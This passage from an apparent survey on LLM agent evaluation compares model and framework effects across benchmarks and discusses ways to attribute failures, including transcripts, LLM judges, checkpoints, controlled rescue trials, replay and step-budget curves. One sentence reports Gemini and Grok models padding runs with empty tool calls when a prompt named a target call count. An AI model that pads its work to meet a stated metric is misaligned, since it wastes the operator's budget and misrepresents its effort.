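| Pi CLI | 19 | 38 |

Claude leads by 5 tasks in OpenHands and trails by 19 in Pi CLI. Only one run per task counts, so another set of runs could easily erase the 5-task lead. Chance is much less likely to explain the full 24-task swing. The grid is therefore good evidence that the framework changes the gap between the models, but weaker evidence that Claude is the better model in OpenHands.

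A model did not always perform best in its own vendor's framework. Claude Code was Claude's best framework on two of the three benchmarks, but OpenHands beat it on Terminal-Bench 4. Codex was never the best framework for GPT-6 Astra. Paying more did not reliably improve success rates either. GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of the Terminal-Bench tasks in Pi CLI at $4.66 per task, and 52% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94.

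One matched pair of runs shows how an interaction can arise. Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image and called the image editor GIMP without the command that makes it quit, which left the program waiting forever. The shell in openJiuwen gave up after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi worked out what was missing, found that GIMP had already written the output file, checked it and passed. The shell in Pi CLI had no default time limit, so the same mistake blocked the run until its 40-minute deadline. The Pi CLI log shows a model that issued a faulty command and never recovered, but the model had no chance to recover. (It was also lucky in openJiuwen, since the file might not have existed.)

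GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its shell commands in Pi CLI, so the lack of a default limit would have hurt it less. This helps explain why a sparse framework can suit one model and handicap another. Two issues complicate the comparison. The same "high" reasoning setting may allow different amounts of thinking in different frameworks. Li, Zhou and colleagues also count runs cut off by errors in the provider's data stream as failures. Such errors ended 25 of Kimi's 62 Pi CLI runs on Terminal-Bench 4, and some testers would count these as infrastructure errors instead.

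### Other evidence for large framework effects

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that frameworks often matter more than models on long tasks when the models are of similar strength. They built three frameworks. The minimal one had no retries, no checks and no way to condense a long context. The second condensed the context and retried failed tool calls. The third also checked the agent's work at every step, watched for repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. Each of three models attempted 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice in each framework, with a limit of 50 steps.

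Moving from the minimal to the full framework raised each model's success rate by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a framework moved it by 2.5 to 5 points. The design favours this outcome, because Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose models that were close together on a leaderboard and frameworks that were deliberately different. They also count six reversals in the models' ranking out of a possible nine, but three of the six involve a lead of half a point, which is a single run out of 200.

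The experiment shows that retries, checks and recovery can help several models. In a simple framework, failures that look like limits of the model may disappear once the developer adds these features.

*Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that Starace pre-registered a comparison of five models in three frameworks on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, and found that the same model's score differed by up to 28 points between frameworks. Pre-registration means fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, which leaves less room to choose a striking result afterwards. The 28-point figure is a maximum, so it doesn't show how much a typical model's score changed.

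Wang and Huang tested four small models, all able to run on a laptop, on 18 tasks in four frameworks. Their own framework, Mingbird, averaged 0.886 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405 for the others. The other frameworks often lost points because the agent stopped early. With the smallest model, 53 of their 54 runs ended within two minutes, although the budget allowed at least ninety. Wang and Huang designed both the framework and the tasks, which may exaggerate its lead. In a more controlled test, they switched off five of Mingbird's checks on whether the work was finished. Scores fell by 0.152 on 18 tasks that were not used to design Mingbird, which supports part of Wang and Huang's explanation.

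In *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the friction between each model and a single framework, then checked whether the model reached its developer's published score. Grok 4.20 did better with separate tools for viewing and editing files than with one tool for both. It also needed files without line numbers, although line numbers help most other models. GPT models tended to edit files through a particular patch format. Claude models worked better when the prompt named a target number of tool calls, but Gemini and Grok padded their runs with empty calls when given the same prompt.

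With these adjustments, the framework matched or exceeded 61 of 66 published scores. This result comes from only one framework, so it isn't a crossed comparison, and the published scores came from other frameworks with their own strengths. Still, it suggests that much of the performance a model loses in an unfamiliar framework is due to interface details that an engineer can fix, and that well-adapted frameworks can produce similar scores. The second point fits some of the evidence on the other side.

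### Evidence that the model matters more

In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They analysed 9,374 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, taken from leaderboard submissions by 19 agents built from 14 models and 8 frameworks. Among agents that used the SWE-agent framework, success rates ranged from 15.1% with Claude 3 Opus to 66.6% with Claude 4 Sonnet, a difference of 51.5 points. Among those that used OpenHands, the difference was 31.5 points.

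Changing the framework had a smaller effect, and it seemed to shrink as models improved. The gap between two frameworks was 19.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that a better model is usually a better investment than a better framework.

The trend is less clear than it appears from these three numbers. The first two compare SWE-agent with OpenHands, but the third compares OpenHands with Sonar, so the frameworks changed along with the model. The gap for Claude 4 Sonnet also widens from 3.8 to 10.2 points when EPAM-AI's agent, which solved 76.8% of the tasks, is included. Kimi K2 has a gap of 12 points between CodeSweep and OpenHands.

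Mehtiyev and Assunção also compare which tasks the agents solved. Agents with the same model had the same outcome on 71% to 93% of tasks, while agents that shared SWE-agent but used different models had the same outcome on 47% to 85%. Part of this difference follows from the gaps between the agents' success rates. If one agent solves 15.1% of the tasks and another solves 66.6%, they can have the same outcome on at most 48.5% of them, so the low end of the second range mostly reflects how much weaker some of the models were.

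The data are also observational. Different teams submitted the agents at different times, with one run per task, and few models appear in more than one framework. But a difference of 51.5 points within a single framework is far too large for these problems to explain. When models are several generations apart, replacing the model affects success rates more than switching between these frameworks.

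*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in each of three frameworks (LangChain, LlamaIndex and Vectara) on 580 office and customer-service scenarios. It reports that a model's average score varied by at most 2 to 3 points between frameworks, though its results show a 3.7-point difference for DeepSeek-V3.2. The models' scores ranged from 63.0 to 74.8. Most of the researchers work at Vectara, which makes one of the frameworks, but the company does not obviously benefit from a finding that the choice of framework hardly matters.

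Small differences in average scores again hide larger ones in individual areas. On the email scenarios, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 86.0 in LlamaIndex and 69.0 in LangChain. LangChain did better in four of the other five areas, so the averages were only about a point apart. The 17-point difference in email scores would still matter to a company that wants an email agent.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies use different models, frameworks and tasks, so a difference in points means something different in each. A formula that Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose puts complete grids on a common scale by dividing up the variation among their scores:

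total variance = variance of the model averages + variance of the framework averages + variance of the interaction residuals

The table gives each term's share. Zhang and colleagues published the LOCA-Bench shares. The other rows come from applying the formula to the average scores from the studies above, weighting every pair equally. Li, Zhou and colleagues also used TUA-Bench, a set of 120 general computer tasks. Some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

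| Benchmark | Models × frameworks | Model | Framework | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardianAgentBench | 6 × 3 | 92% | 2% | 7% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 5 × 4 | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| VitaBench | 4 × 4 | 86% | 3% | 11% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 4 × 4 | 58% | 13% | 29% |
| 45 long repair tasks | 4 × 4 | 34% | 34% | 32% |
| TUA-Bench | 5 × 4 | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| ClawMark | 3 × 4 | 29% | 30% | 42% |
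| AgentSkillOS | 3 × 4 | 11% | 58% | 31% |
| LOCA-Bench | 4 × 4 | 9% | 67% | 23% |
| 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 3 × 3 | 3% | 88% | 9% |

The interaction share includes chance variation, which is probably larger where each model-framework pair made only one attempt per task. Even so, with the same four models and four frameworks, the framework share is 3% on VitaBench and 67% on LOCA-Bench, so whether the model or the framework matters more depends on the benchmark.

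The type of task explains much of this. On VitaBench, Zhang and colleagues disabled the frameworks' own tools, and every agent acted through the same business functions. Naik and colleagues gave every framework the same prompt and tools, and their scenarios averaged only about two rounds of tool calls. These conditions leave little room for frameworks to differ. LOCA-Bench requires an agent to keep track of a very long context, and AgentSkillOS requires it to find the right instructions and hand over a file, so the framework has many more chances to help or hinder the agent.

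Task length may also explain why two of the results on software repair differ. The 45 long tasks are a subset of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because a human developer would need at least an hour for each. Mehtiyev and Assunção used all 500. If frameworks matter mainly on long tasks, the many short tasks in the full set will dilute the difference between frameworks.

The choice of models matters just as much. The three models in the grid at the bottom of the table were nearly equal by design, so the model explains little of the variation. On Terminal-Bench 4, the model's share is large because average results ranged from about 4 tasks solved for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 34 for GPT-6 Astra. The framework's share is small there, but frameworks can still matter for individual models. Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks in one framework and 19 in another, while other models showed the opposite pattern,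 so the framework averages barely differ.

The more the frameworks differ, the larger their effect on success rates. Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared a bare framework with one that has many safeguards. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that two mature frameworks may differ very little when engineers have adapted both to a popular model.

Stronger models probably depend less on the framework, since they can do more of its work themselves. The results for small local models and for successive Claude models on SWE-bench Verified both suggest this. But success rates close to 80% also leave less room for frameworks to differ, especially when every agent fails some of the same tasks. The differences return on harder tasks. Claude Opus 5 is much stronger than the Claude models in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, but its results on Terminal-Bench 4 still vary by 27 points across frameworks.

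### What a finite panel can show

Running the same model in different frameworks can show that a framework caused a failure, provided that the model's success in another framework is repeatable. If testers try several frameworks and pick the one with the best score, that score will be partly due to luck. Fresh runs in the chosen framework would show how much of its advantage remains.

Comparing frameworks cannot prove a capability limit, because the model might still succeed in an untested one. In 900 LOCA-Bench runs across three independently developed frameworks, MiniMax M3's best success rate in any of them was 24%. Most testers would have considered this ample evidence of a weak model, but the results from a fourth framework, Codex CLI, showed that this conclusion would have been wrong.

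Testing a model in more frameworks makes a claim about the model more credible only if the frameworks differ in ways that matter for the task. If three frameworks all lacked a time limit on shell commands, Kimi K3 would have been left waiting for GIMP in each of them. Another model's success also doesn't rule out the framework as the cause of a failure, since MiniMax M3 and Qwen did well on ClawMark in the same framework where Kimi K2.7 scored 12.

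Even so, a developer who has used only one framework could learn a lot by running the excluded tasks in one other good framework, since any repeatable success there would show that a task was wrongly excluded.

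## Finding the cause of an individual failure

Rerunning a task in a second framework can show that the framework mattered, but not what went wrong in a particular run. To find that out, an engineer has to read the record of the run or experiment on the run. The quickest method is to check how the process ended, and the most informative is to remove one suspected obstacle and see whether the agent then succeeds.

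### Exit codes

Ordinary programs often raise an error at the point where they fail. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an LLM agent can instead fail silently, sometimes because of an early bad decision whose consequences appear many steps later. The agent writes a confident closing message, and the process stops with an exit code of zero, the number that normally means nothing went wrong.

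Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested how well error signals identify failed runs in simulated customer service. In pairs of one failed and one successful run, checking for errors from the agent's tools identified the failed run about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a larger set of runs, choosing the run with more steps was correct about 72% of the time.

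Exit codes are more useful for infrastructure errors, since a crashed container usually leaves a recognisable exception.

### Reading the transcript

The transcript, or log of a run, ideally includes everything the model read as well as everything it did, because many framework failures are visible only in the model's input. When Codex's framework deleted the record of earlier edits, a log of only the model's actions would have made it look as if the model had started over for no reason.

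A log that includes the model's inputs can be used to check whether the framework withheld facts the model needed. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems as personal assistants over 60 simulated days. For five systems that shared a framework, it archived the model's inputs in two of the three rounds of runs. In 460 of 1,295 failures (35.5%), the key facts were still in the last input before the deadline. The framework can't have caused those failures by withholding the facts, though it may have contributed in some other way.

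The same study shows how often a transcript has too little evidence to identify the cause of a failure. A language model proposed a main problem for each of 1,936 failures, and human reviewers checked every proposal against the log. They marked 21.3% of cases as having insufficient evidence. For the system with the highest success rate, the figure was 38.9%.

People who read the record of a failed run also disagree about what caused the failure. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, a 2026 benchmark of failed multi-agent runs, annotators named the component mainly responsible for each failure and the step where the failure began. Their initial agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement.

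Even complete agreement on a label would not show that it identifies the cause of a failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that a label based on a finished transcript cannot distinguish a cause from something that merely accompanies the failure. Its example is MAST, a list of 14 failure types drawn from 150 logs, in which failures to verify work are also common in successful runs. An engineer who reads only failed runs may blame the many skipped checks without knowing how often successful runs skip them too.

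Giving a failure a single label also means choosing one cause from a chain of events. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the framework retrieves outdated information, the model makes a plausible but wrong plan from it, the agent carries out the plan faithfully, and a check catches the problem late. Someone labeling this failure could reasonably blame the retrieval, the plan or the late check.

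### Language models as judges

Reading long transcripts is slow, so developers often ask a language-model judge what went wrong. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well this works. It contains failed runs of multi-agent systems, each labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive mistake. Some are fairly short runs by automatically generated systems, and the rest are longer runs by hand-crafted systems. In the original results, the judge correctly identified the step containing the decisive mistake in 25.5% of the runs by automatically generated systems and 8.8% of those by hand-crafted systems.

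Later methods do better but still often miss the labelled step. *FALAT* (2026), which searches the dependencies between steps, named that step in 46.0% of the short runs and 29.1% of the long ones. The best published results that Naagarajan and Streif list in October 2026 are 52% and 28%.

Naming the responsible agent is easier than finding the step where a run failed. FALAT named the right agent in 68.0% of the short runs and 73.0% of the long ones. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports a much larger gap for GPT-4o, which named the right agent in 59.8% of the long runs but the right step in only 6.9%. Those runs involve 5.7 agents on average but many more steps, so a judge can often blame the right agent for the wrong reason. Choosing among cooperating agents is also a different task from deciding whether the model or the framework caused a failure, so even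 perfect agent accuracy would not show that a judge can tell those two causes apart.

Using a bigger model doesn't reliably make it easier to find the step that caused a failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model named the right step less often than a 0.5-billion-parameter one in the short runs. On another set of failures, *Diagnosing with Insights* tested GPT-5.1 as a plain judge with a list of failure types. The model named the right step in 3.6% of cases and the right type in 18.2%. Showing it the correct solution lowered step accuracy to 2.0%. A more structured analysis reached 28% to 31% for steps and 42% to 46% for types.

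Some of these errors occur because many failures have no decisive step to find. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed customer-service runs to look for an action that had made the goal unreachable. They found one in only 66 (11.1%). In the others, the agent stopped while success was still possible, and the convention is to label the point where it stopped. Always choosing the last step, without reading the run, was correct 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of such runs. When the researchers explained the convention to one judge, its accuracy on one set rose from 41% to 85%.

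Researchers can avoid disputed labels by causing the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor, contains 12,326 failures made by replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting one error. But Xu and Gao (*Auditing Failure Attribution*, 2026) found that the injected errors are recognisable. On 311 runs of a text-game agent, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 identified the faulty step in 56% to 59% of cases, while a simple word-based classifier that processed each step separately identified it in all 311.

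The injection also left no reasoning text after the faulty step. Judges trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps. On a benchmark that mixes injected and natural failures, a similar classifier was right on 65.7% of the injected failures but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 was right on 48.1% and 54.5% respectively, so it was doing more than detecting injected text. Even so, a judge's accuracy on artificial errors doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on real ones.

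The verdict can also depend on which categories the judge is allowed to choose from. The judge prompt in *Co-Harness* (2026) describes the judge as an expert in agent scaffolding and offers six root causes. Five concern the framework, such as an ambiguous prompt or a tool schema error, and the sixth is "agent_error". In *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026) also gave their judges six categories: four for the agent's planning, actions, beliefs and recovery, one for validation or the framework, and one for the environment. A developer who counts judge labels to divide failures between model and framework should expect the result to depend on the categories offered.

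### When judges agree

Lohrasbi and colleagues used five models to diagnose each run of a cyberattack agent in a test network. In one setting, all five identified planning as the problem in the run by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. For GPT-5.1 in the same setting, two identified planning and two identified validation or the framework. The researchers kept such ties. They treated consensus as a sign of consistency because they had no human labels to check it against.

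A unanimous verdict is stronger evidence when the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each of five judges chooses between "model" and "framework" and is right 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five are right in 7.8% of cases and all five are wrong in 1.0%, so a unanimous panel is right about 88% of the time. If they always make the same errors, every verdict is unanimous and only 60% are right. Real judges probably fall in between, because they read the same log, follow the same instructions and were trained on similar data. Two of the five judges on this panel were versions of GPT-5.6.

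In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) compared agreement between models with a more practical measure, whether a model's proposed correction repaired the failed run. They asked 13 models to diagnose 62 failed runs, applied each correction and let the agent continue. GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about where the run went wrong, choosing their most common step in 87% of cases, but it ranked eighth at repairing the failures. The correlation between the agreement and repair rankings was 0.43.

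Agreement does carry some information, since corrections at the step most other models chose raised success by 48.1 points, compared with 30.5 points for corrections elsewhere. The differences between models were too small to rank them reliably, which may partly explain the low correlation. Still, a developer who used agreement to select a judge could easily have picked the wrong one.

### Checkpoints

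A checkpoint is an intermediate result that the evaluator can verify, such as the agent having opened the right file. Checkpoints record how far a run got, so the evaluator does not have to rely on opinion about where it went wrong. If the agent must complete stages in order, the evaluator can also use checkpoints to calculate each stage's stage-conditional rate, which is the success rate among runs that passed the previous stage, as in the sensor-data example.

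*I2O2I-Nav* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated robot that had to leave one building, travel outdoors, enter another and find an object. A vision-language model planned and checked the work of separate navigation models. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of missions.

| Stage | Missions starting it | Missions completing it | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
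| Leave the building | 174 | 79 | 45.4% |
| Travel outdoors | 79 | 63 | 79.7% |
| Enter the other building | 63 | 33 | 52.4% |
| Find the object | 33 | 7 | 21.2% |

The product of the four rates is the overall success rate, because each numerator cancels the next denominator:

79/174 × 63/79 × 33/63 × 7/33 = 7/174 = 4.0%

The cancellation works only if every successful run passes through every stage. If an agent can skip a stage and still succeed, the evaluator needs an extra term for those runs, just as it does for successes from abnormal endings.

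The rates for later stages are less certain because they are based on fewer runs. The 95% interval is roughly 38% to 53% for leaving the building and 11% to 38% for finding the object. A simpler framework with the same navigation models completed the last stage in 2 of the 10 missions that reached it (20.0%). With so few missions, the closeness of that rate to 21.2% is weak evidence that the two frameworks perform equally well at this stage.

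The runs that reach a late stage are also a selected group. The object search here involved only missions in which the robot had entered the second building, and it began wherever the previous stage had left the robot. When Shu and colleagues tested the search separately, with its own starting positions, it succeeded 40.5% of the time. Selection and awkward starting positions could both have contributed to the difference. For the same reason, fixing the entrance stage might not raise overall success to the 7.7% implied by the table. That figure holds only if the 30 missions now failing at the entrance would find the object as often as the others.

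### A controlled test of one obstacle

Checkpoints show where an agent failed, but not why. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang et al., 2026) uses them to find a likely obstacle, then tests it with an experiment. Its main task is set in a small simulated computer network. The agent has to find a generated value, carry out 2, 8 or 20 other actions, and then reuse the value to obtain the final result.

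The task is supposed to measure whether an agent can reuse a value it saw earlier. An agent that never sees the value provides no evidence about this ability. The crucial checkpoint is therefore whether the exact value appears in the agent's record, and an attempt to find it earns no credit.

Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 5 of 15 runs, compared with all 15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Flash found the value in only 6 runs and succeeded in 5 of them, so 9 of its 10 failures happened before it had anything to reuse. The overall success rate alone would make it look bad at reusing information. With only six runs, its success rate after finding the value could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. Flash found the value in 1 of 5 runs of the short version, 1 of 5 of the medium version and 4 of 5 of the long one. The versions differ only after that point, and samples this small can easily produce such a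 pattern by chance.

The transcripts suggested an explanation. In failed runs, Flash kept trying to log in through SSH, a protocol for remote access, when it should have been exploring the web services. Shao and colleagues treated this as a hypothesis and generated 92 new instances of the eight-action version to test it. Flash attempted each instance three times:

- In the rescue condition, it received a message after its second completed command that distinguished the web services from the SSH service. The message did not reveal the file, the value or any password.
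- In the placebo condition, it received a message of the same length at the same point, with no useful guidance.
- In the baseline condition, it received no message.

The placebo separates the effect of the guidance from the effect of interrupting the agent. In a pilot with five instances, Flash found the value in five runs with the rescue message, four with the placebo and two with no message, which suggested that almost any message would help. In the main trial, however, Flash did worse with the placebo than with no message, finding the value in 64.7% of runs compared with 72.9%, among the 85 instances with valid runs in both conditions.

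The researchers fixed the messages, the order of the runs and the main analysis in advance. They later repeated the trial with Gemini 3.7 Flash, changing only the model.

| Result | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the value, with guidance | 83/87 (95.4%) | 72/91 (79.1%) |
| Saw the value, with placebo | 57/87 (65.5%) | 90/91 (98.9%) |
| Completed the task, with guidance | 82/87 (94.3%) | 28/91 (30.8%) |
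| Completed the task, with placebo | 56/87 (64.4%) | 40/91 (44.0%) |
| Completed the task after seeing the value, all conditions | 205/210 (97.6%) | 90/249 (36.1%) |

With the guidance, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash runs that found the value was 29.9 percentage points higher than with the placebo. Results differed on 32 instances, with 29 favouring the guidance and 3 the placebo. If the guidance had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in a million. This result supports the explanation from the transcripts. Runs that saw the value succeeded 97.6% of the time, so reusing it was not the main difficulty.

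### The missing runs

The table has 87 pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of 92 because some runs crashed. The same exception in the experiment's own software ended seven of the 276 runs. Five were placebo runs, two were baseline runs and none were rescue runs. The original plan did not explicitly cover such crashes, but Shao and colleagues documented a rule excluding the crashed runs before looking at the outcomes. They did not repeat or replace these runs.

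All five missing outcomes in the main comparison are from placebo runs, so excluding them could have biased the result. The researchers therefore tested both extremes. If all five runs would have found the value, the evidence is exactly as strong as before, because the matching rescue runs also found it and the pairs would be ties. If none would have, the split becomes 34 to 3 and the evidence is stronger. Based on the published counts, the benefit of the guidance across all 92 instances is between 28 and 34 percentage points.

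Readers can do this check because the study kept a record of every scheduled run. If the researchers had rerun the crashed ones without reporting it, readers could not calculate these limits.

### The same guidance with a newer model

With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the guidance made the agent less likely to find the value. In 20 instances the agent found the value under only one of the two conditions, and in 19 of those it was the placebo. One placebo run is missing, but the conclusion is the same under either assumption about its result. Task completion also fell, from 44.0% to 30.8%, but chance could explain that difference (p = 0.08).

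The newer model almost always found the value without help, but it later failed in nearly two-thirds of the runs that reached this point. An explanation that was correct for one model was clearly wrong for its successor in the same framework. The study doesn't establish why the newer model failed later or why the guidance hurt performance.

The reversal also shows a weakness in the rescue rate, the share of failed runs that succeed when one suspected obstacle is removed. The rate counts only runs that could improve, so it will be above zero whenever results vary by chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 31 placebo runs and completed 29 of the same instances with guidance, a rescue rate of 94%. Gemini 3.7 Flash failed 51 and completed 14 of those with guidance, or 27%. The newer model also failed with guidance on 26 of the 40 instances it had completed with the placebo, so the 27% alone doesn't show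 that the guidance fixed a quarter of the failures.

A framework could include this guidance in its prompt. If a reasonable framework is allowed to explain which service uses which protocol, many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures were framework failures under the counterfactual test. The same prompt would probably have made Gemini 3.7 Flash worse at finding the value, so the obstacle depends on both the model and the framework. The trial covers only one task and two models, and the effect may be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

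### Replaying a single run

A trial over many instances shows what usually goes wrong. To test an explanation for one particular run, an engineer can restore the environment to an earlier point, change one action and let the agent continue. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the model generate one step again and measures how the outcomes shift. Canale and Soulis replace the action with a proposed correction, continue the run five times, and calculate:

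causal repair = success rate after the correction − success rate after the original action

The second term is a placebo, because an agent may do better just by getting another try. The agents had repeated all 62 failures in new attempts and rarely recovered from them after an early restart. Yet restarting at a random step with the original action succeeded 27.7% of the time. Grok 4.7, the best model at diagnosis, achieved a causal repair of 51.3 points, and 5 of the failures could not be repaired by any model.

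In one run, an agent handling refunds for late deliveries had sent the customer an incomplete email. Nine models replaced that email, and with seven of the replacements the agent succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five after the original email. Two other models went back nine steps and made the agent look up an order, which led to three successes, compared with none for the placebo. A plausible diagnosis can also make the outcome worse. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of the last refund, and the agent failed all five continuations, though it had succeeded in three of five when it repeated its original refund.

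Intervening at either the email or the earlier lookup was useful, but a benchmark that accepts only one step as correct would have scored one of them as wrong. Canale and Soulis therefore distinguish an effective repair from the original cause. An agent that ignores a policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40 may succeed after a correction at either step.

Fixing a failure by replacing the model's action doesn't prove that the model was at fault either. In 17 of the 33 failures on tasks with images, the agent had never opened an attachment, and the most effective corrections often just made it open one. A framework that displayed attachments automatically might have prevented the same failures.

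A run that still fails after a repair is also ambiguous, since it may contain more than one obstacle. In follow-up tests for *OptionWorld*, reminders sometimes got an agent working again, but it still missed the deadline because of later steps.

These limits affect what the engineer in the invented example can say about the ten wrong answers. After reading the transcripts, the engineer can report that the answers look like reasoning errors. With checkpoints, the engineer can add that the agent had already found the information it needed. Neither observation establishes a capability limit, because the engineer hasn't tested whether the same model would have succeeded in a better framework.

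## Runs that exhaust their step limit

Running out of steps was the most common failure in the invented 20-task example, accounting for 14 of the 38. Each of these runs shows that the agent had not succeeded within the limit, though an engineer might set them aside because they contain neither a wrong answer nor an obvious software fault. Whether the agent would have succeeded with more steps is unknown, and the odds depend on what it was doing when the framework stopped it.

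### Looping, slow progress and near misses

An agent can reach its step limit while repeating itself, while making slow progress, or one step before success, and all three cases look the same in a table of results.

The agent that had to raise the pay of security staff had already made the right update when it reached its step limit, and it needed only one more step to submit.

*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) gives an example of slow progress from a simpler setting, where a model answers a maths question in a single response of at most 4,096 tokens. The question asks for the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. In one response, Qwen3-8B tested small primes one at a time and had reached 43 when it hit the limit, with eleven more to test up to and including 97. At that pace, a limit of about 8,000 tokens would probably have been enough to reach 97. The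 model might still have made a mistake at that point, since in another response it tested 97, got the remainder wrong and settled on 353.

An agent stuck in a loop, like those in the Gemini-CLI bug reports that kept retrying a failed call, would probably keep looping if given more steps. Several facts in the log help distinguish the three cases.

| Fact in the log | Looping | Slow progress | Near miss |
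|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated commands | Many, with the same results | Few | Few |
| Last steps before the limit | Nothing new found or finished | New findings or finished subtasks | Final checks or submission |
| State of the work | Unchanged for many steps | Partly done | The grader would accept it, or nearly so |
| Likely effect of more steps | None | Success if the budget is large enough | Success within a few steps |

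Repetition is the easiest of these to count. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured it in agents that reverse-engineer compiled programs to recover a hidden string. Failed runs repeated commands more than successful ones for every model and prompting strategy compared. If one picks a failed and a successful run at random, the failed one has more repetition about 68% to 74% of the time, ignoring ties. The tendency is clear but too weak to classify a single run.

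Checkpoints can help, although a run that reaches a late checkpoint isn't necessarily close to success. Benkraouda and colleagues divide the work into eight stages. On the harder of their two sets of challenges, 54% of the unsolved runs had built a solver (a script meant to produce the flag), but only 19% had worked out the conditions the flag must satisfy. At least 35% of the unsolved runs therefore had a solver without having worked out those conditions, and more steps might only have let them rerun the wrong script.

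The most direct check for near misses is to run the grader on whatever the agent had produced when it hit the step limit. This requires no judgement about the log, but it works only for tasks the grader can score without a formal submission.

It also matters which limit stopped the run. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of ways to shorten an agent's context, classifies every attempt as solved, out of time, out of steps, submitted but wrong, or other. On the same software tasks, GLM often ran out of time under some of these methods, while Devstral often ran out of steps. Raising only the step limit would have done little for GLM.

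Some frameworks end loops before the budget runs out. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to stop a run after at least three consecutive submissions with the same meaning. This saves tokens, but the stopped runs no longer count as exhausted, so the number of exhausted runs depends partly on the framework's stopping rules. *WORLDBENCH* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) records repeated operations and reports limit hits separately from the pass rate, which makes such differences easier to see.

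### The success-by-budget curve

A single success rate describes one budget. The success-by-budget curve, S(b), gives the share of all scheduled runs that succeeded within budget b:

S(b) = runs that succeeded using no more than b / all scheduled runs

McFadyen and colleagues calculate their curves by counting each run as zero until it first succeeds and as one from then on. Runs that never succeed stay in the average as zeros, so the curve never falls.

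Suppose the agent in the 20-task example had a limit of 40 steps. Its 100 runs might have gone as follows.

| Steps | Succeeded | Ended without success | Still running | S(b) | Success rate among ended runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 4 | 66 | 30% | 88.2% |
| 20 | 50 | 12 | 38 | 50% | 80.6% |
| 40 | 62 | 24 | 14 | 62% | 72.1% |

Because every run had the same limit, the engineer knows S(b) for any budget up to 40 steps. For larger budgets, S(b) could be anywhere from 62%, if none of the 14 unfinished runs would ever have succeeded, to 76%, if all of them would have. A run's log may make one outcome more likely for that run, but the success counts alone don't narrow the range.

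The success rate among finished runs, shown in the last column, falls even as the agent solves more tasks. Jiang and colleagues point out that accuracy among completed responses is measured on a different group at each budget. Easy tasks tend to finish early, so a short limit can make this rate look excellent.

An evaluator can draw the curve without rerunning the agent at every budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which tests security agents, recalculates the results of completed runs as if each had been stopped after spending $0.80. This assumes the agent would have behaved the same way under the lower limit. Many frameworks tell the agent how much of its budget remains, and an agent with 20 steps might plan differently from one with 40. The recalculated curve therefore shows when these runs succeeded, and a real 20-step limit could give a somewhat higher or lower success rate.

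The unit of the budget also affects the comparison. While Kimi K3 waited for the image editor GIMP to close, it used time but no steps. Token budgets count the same context repeatedly, because the framework usually resends it with every call. In one month of runs in *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), 99% of the tokens were input, most of which had already been processed in earlier calls. Only 6% of all tokens required new computation. Two agents with the same total-token limit can therefore do very different amounts of work.

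The same study shows how failures caused by a tight limit can look like a lack of capability. With a budget of 115,000 output tokens, one model passed only 1 of 48 construction tasks. In the 47 failures, the agent spent its budget before writing anything, so there was no construction work to judge.

### Censoring and competing events

*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (Lotan, Feldman and Romano, 2026) defines an agent's time-to-success as the number of interactions it needs to complete a task, or infinity if it never would. If a run is stopped after 40 steps without success, we know only that its time-to-success is more than 40, which could mean 41, 400 or infinity. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored.

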